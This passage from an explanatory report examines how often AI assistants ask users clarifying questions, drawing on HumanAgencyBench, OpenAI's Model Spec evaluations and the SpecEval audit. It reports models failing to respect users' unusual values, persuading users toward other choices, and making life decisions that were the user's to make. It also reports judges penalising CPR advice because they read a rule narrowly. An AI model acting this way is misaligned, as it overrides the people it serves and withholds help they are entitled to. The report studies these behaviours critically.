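The tests resembled the running example. GPT-4.1 wrote requests from imaginary users who wanted a recommended course of action, on topics that included personal finance and home maintenance. Each request had some concrete detail but left out a crucial fact that the user would know. The instructions required it to be "extremely obvious" what was missing. GPT-4.1 also rated 3,000 candidate requests for quality, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. They sorted these into 500 groups by similarity and took the most typical request from each.

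OpenAI's o3 graded the answers. Each answer started with 10 points and lost some for each fault, such as 4 points if its questions missed the most important unknown fact. A model's score is its average as a percentage of the maximum, not the share of its answers that contained a question. The mean score across all the models was 24.2 percent.

| Model | Released | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|
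| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 10.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 49.9% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 78.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | August 2025 | 81.4% |

Twelve older models scored below 10 percent, which means they almost never asked. Scores have risen since then, but not steadily with ability. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than several later Claude models, while o3, a strong reasoning model, scored close to zero. The choice of grader seems to matter little, because three other models graded most of the same answers and ranked the assistants for asking in nearly the same order.

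An assistant can give good advice and still get a low score. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess the missing fact or offer information for several cases instead of asking, but they treat asking as generally better for the user's agency. An assistant that proposes a hedged plan or a good set of plans therefore tends to score lower on the benchmark. They also accept that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer, and advise against trying to maximise the score.

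The tests also cover only one turn and don't measure whether the answers to the questions would have improved the advice. Models differ considerably in how much they gain from each question, so a model that asks questions in every conversation may still waste its users' time.

### Results for 2026 models

Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on six behaviours, such as correcting misinformation and encouraging learning, with 100 requests for each. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 72.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 71.3 percent. The other seven models, which included GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged between 30.9 and 44.2 percent. These averages combine all six behaviours, so they don't show which models ask questions most often.

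The study does show that a developer's system prompt can noticeably change how often the same model asks users questions. One prompt told the models to support the user's autonomy, and another told them to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. On average, the models scored 12.9 points higher for asking with the first prompt than with the second. The difference was 22.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6-Luna.

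### Respecting unusual costs and personal decisions

Asking helps only if the assistant then respects the answer. Another part of HumanAgencyBench tested whether models respect harmless but very unusual values, such as a strong preference for certain numbers. Each user had to choose between an option that fitted their value and one that most people would prefer, such as one that paid more. A model scored well if it accepted the value and helped the user act on it. The mean score was 42.1 percent in the original tests, and Anthropic's models had the lowest average of any developer, at 25.1 percent.

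Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values because ordinary moral and political ones might have triggered safety filters. The models may be more respectful of familiar reasons. Still, the result is concerning for people with unusual priorities. If someone explained that they would rather work every evening than leave a flat that others would find easy to give up, the assistant might still try to persuade them to move.

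Models also often made decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic want to leave to the user. In a third set of tests, users asked the model to make an important life decision and said they would act on its answer. The models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent for leaving the decision to the user, and OpenAI's averaged 26.1 percent. These models predate both companies' 2026 documents, so the results don't show that either company has failed to follow its current guidance.

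### Do models follow their developers' rules?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks how well its models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that test 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 80 percent for o3, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

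Three of these models also appear in HumanAgencyBench, where the score for asking rose from 4.3 percent for o3 to 81.4 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Compliance with the Spec rose only from 80 to 89 percent between the same two models. The gains can differ this much because asking is a small part of the Spec, and because a model can follow OpenAI's rule by answering and stating its assumptions. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of how often a model asks.

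The test is also too coarse to show whether a model asks at the right times. It averages fewer than three conversations for each point it tests, and Guo and Wolfe describe them as simple, everyday cases. The test leaves out agents that take actions, whose wrong assumptions can do the most damage. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, and it may have favoured its own reading of the rules.

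In *SpecEval*, outside researchers Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 16 models against guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote test requests for each rule, and the researchers kept 20 per rule. For the main result, a model from each company answered the requests and then judged whether its own answers followed its company's rules. By this standard, Anthropic's model complied 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent.

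A company's model should at least follow the company's rules as the model itself interprets them, so these gaps are informative. But the researchers chose requests to produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers, so the figures don't show how often models break rules in ordinary use. The audit also used Anthropic's 2023 constitution and an earlier version of the Model Spec.

Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI rule told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose. By contrast, a rule to ask "when appropriate" leaves each judge to decide what is appropriate, so two judges could reasonably disagree about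 the same answer.

### Training on people's ratings

Developers often train models on people's ratings of individual answers, which may make the models less likely to ask questions. Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models checked less often than people that they had understood the other speaker, for example by asking for clarification. Training on common preference data reduced these checks further.

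A likely reason is that raters see a question before it has produced any benefit. Suppose a rater compares a reply that proposes evening shifts with one that asks about the person's time, and leaving the $300 gap open puts a burden of 10 on the person. The rater would prefer the shifts, because their expected burden is 4.4, while the question alone leaves the person without a plan and with the full burden of 10. Once the person has answered and received a plan, however, the total burden of asking is only 2.2, so asking is the better approach if the person wouldn't reply to the proposed shifts.

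In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed judging a clarifying question by the answers it leads to in the next turn. Models trained this way got better at answering ambiguous factual questions. The same method could in principle train an assistant to ask what users find costly, but someone would have to judge the resulting plans for people who find different things costly, which is harder than checking a fact.

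Developers can evidently change the habit quickly, so ratings don't make it permanent. GPT-5 Thinking came out less than four months after o3 and scored 77 points higher for asking. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show what caused the increase.

### Clear requests with unknown costs

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on clarification mainly concern what the user means. But in the running example, the request to close a $300 monthly gap is clear, and all four plans would achieve it. An assistant could interpret the request correctly and still recommend evening shifts to a parent who has nobody to look after the children.

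OpenAI's concern with costly actions doesn't clearly cover this case either, because its examples are mostly about what an agent does. In the OpenAI (2025) edition of the Spec, an agent told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the user's files. An assistant that suggests moving house has only written a reply, and the costly step comes later, when the person gives notice on their flat. The reply is easy to correct, so a model that considers only the reply has little reason to ask.

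Some of the developers' broader values could apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "care" as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected, and Anthropic's unstated standards could include a plan that the person can carry out. But a model has to know those circumstances before it can attend to them, and neither value specifies whether it should ask about them, assume the user is typical, or offer plans for several kinds of people.

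HumanAgencyBench has much the same gap, since its requests leave out something obvious. A budget request that gives income, rent and savings may look complete to both the assistant and the user, even though neither has considered who would be at home in the evenings.
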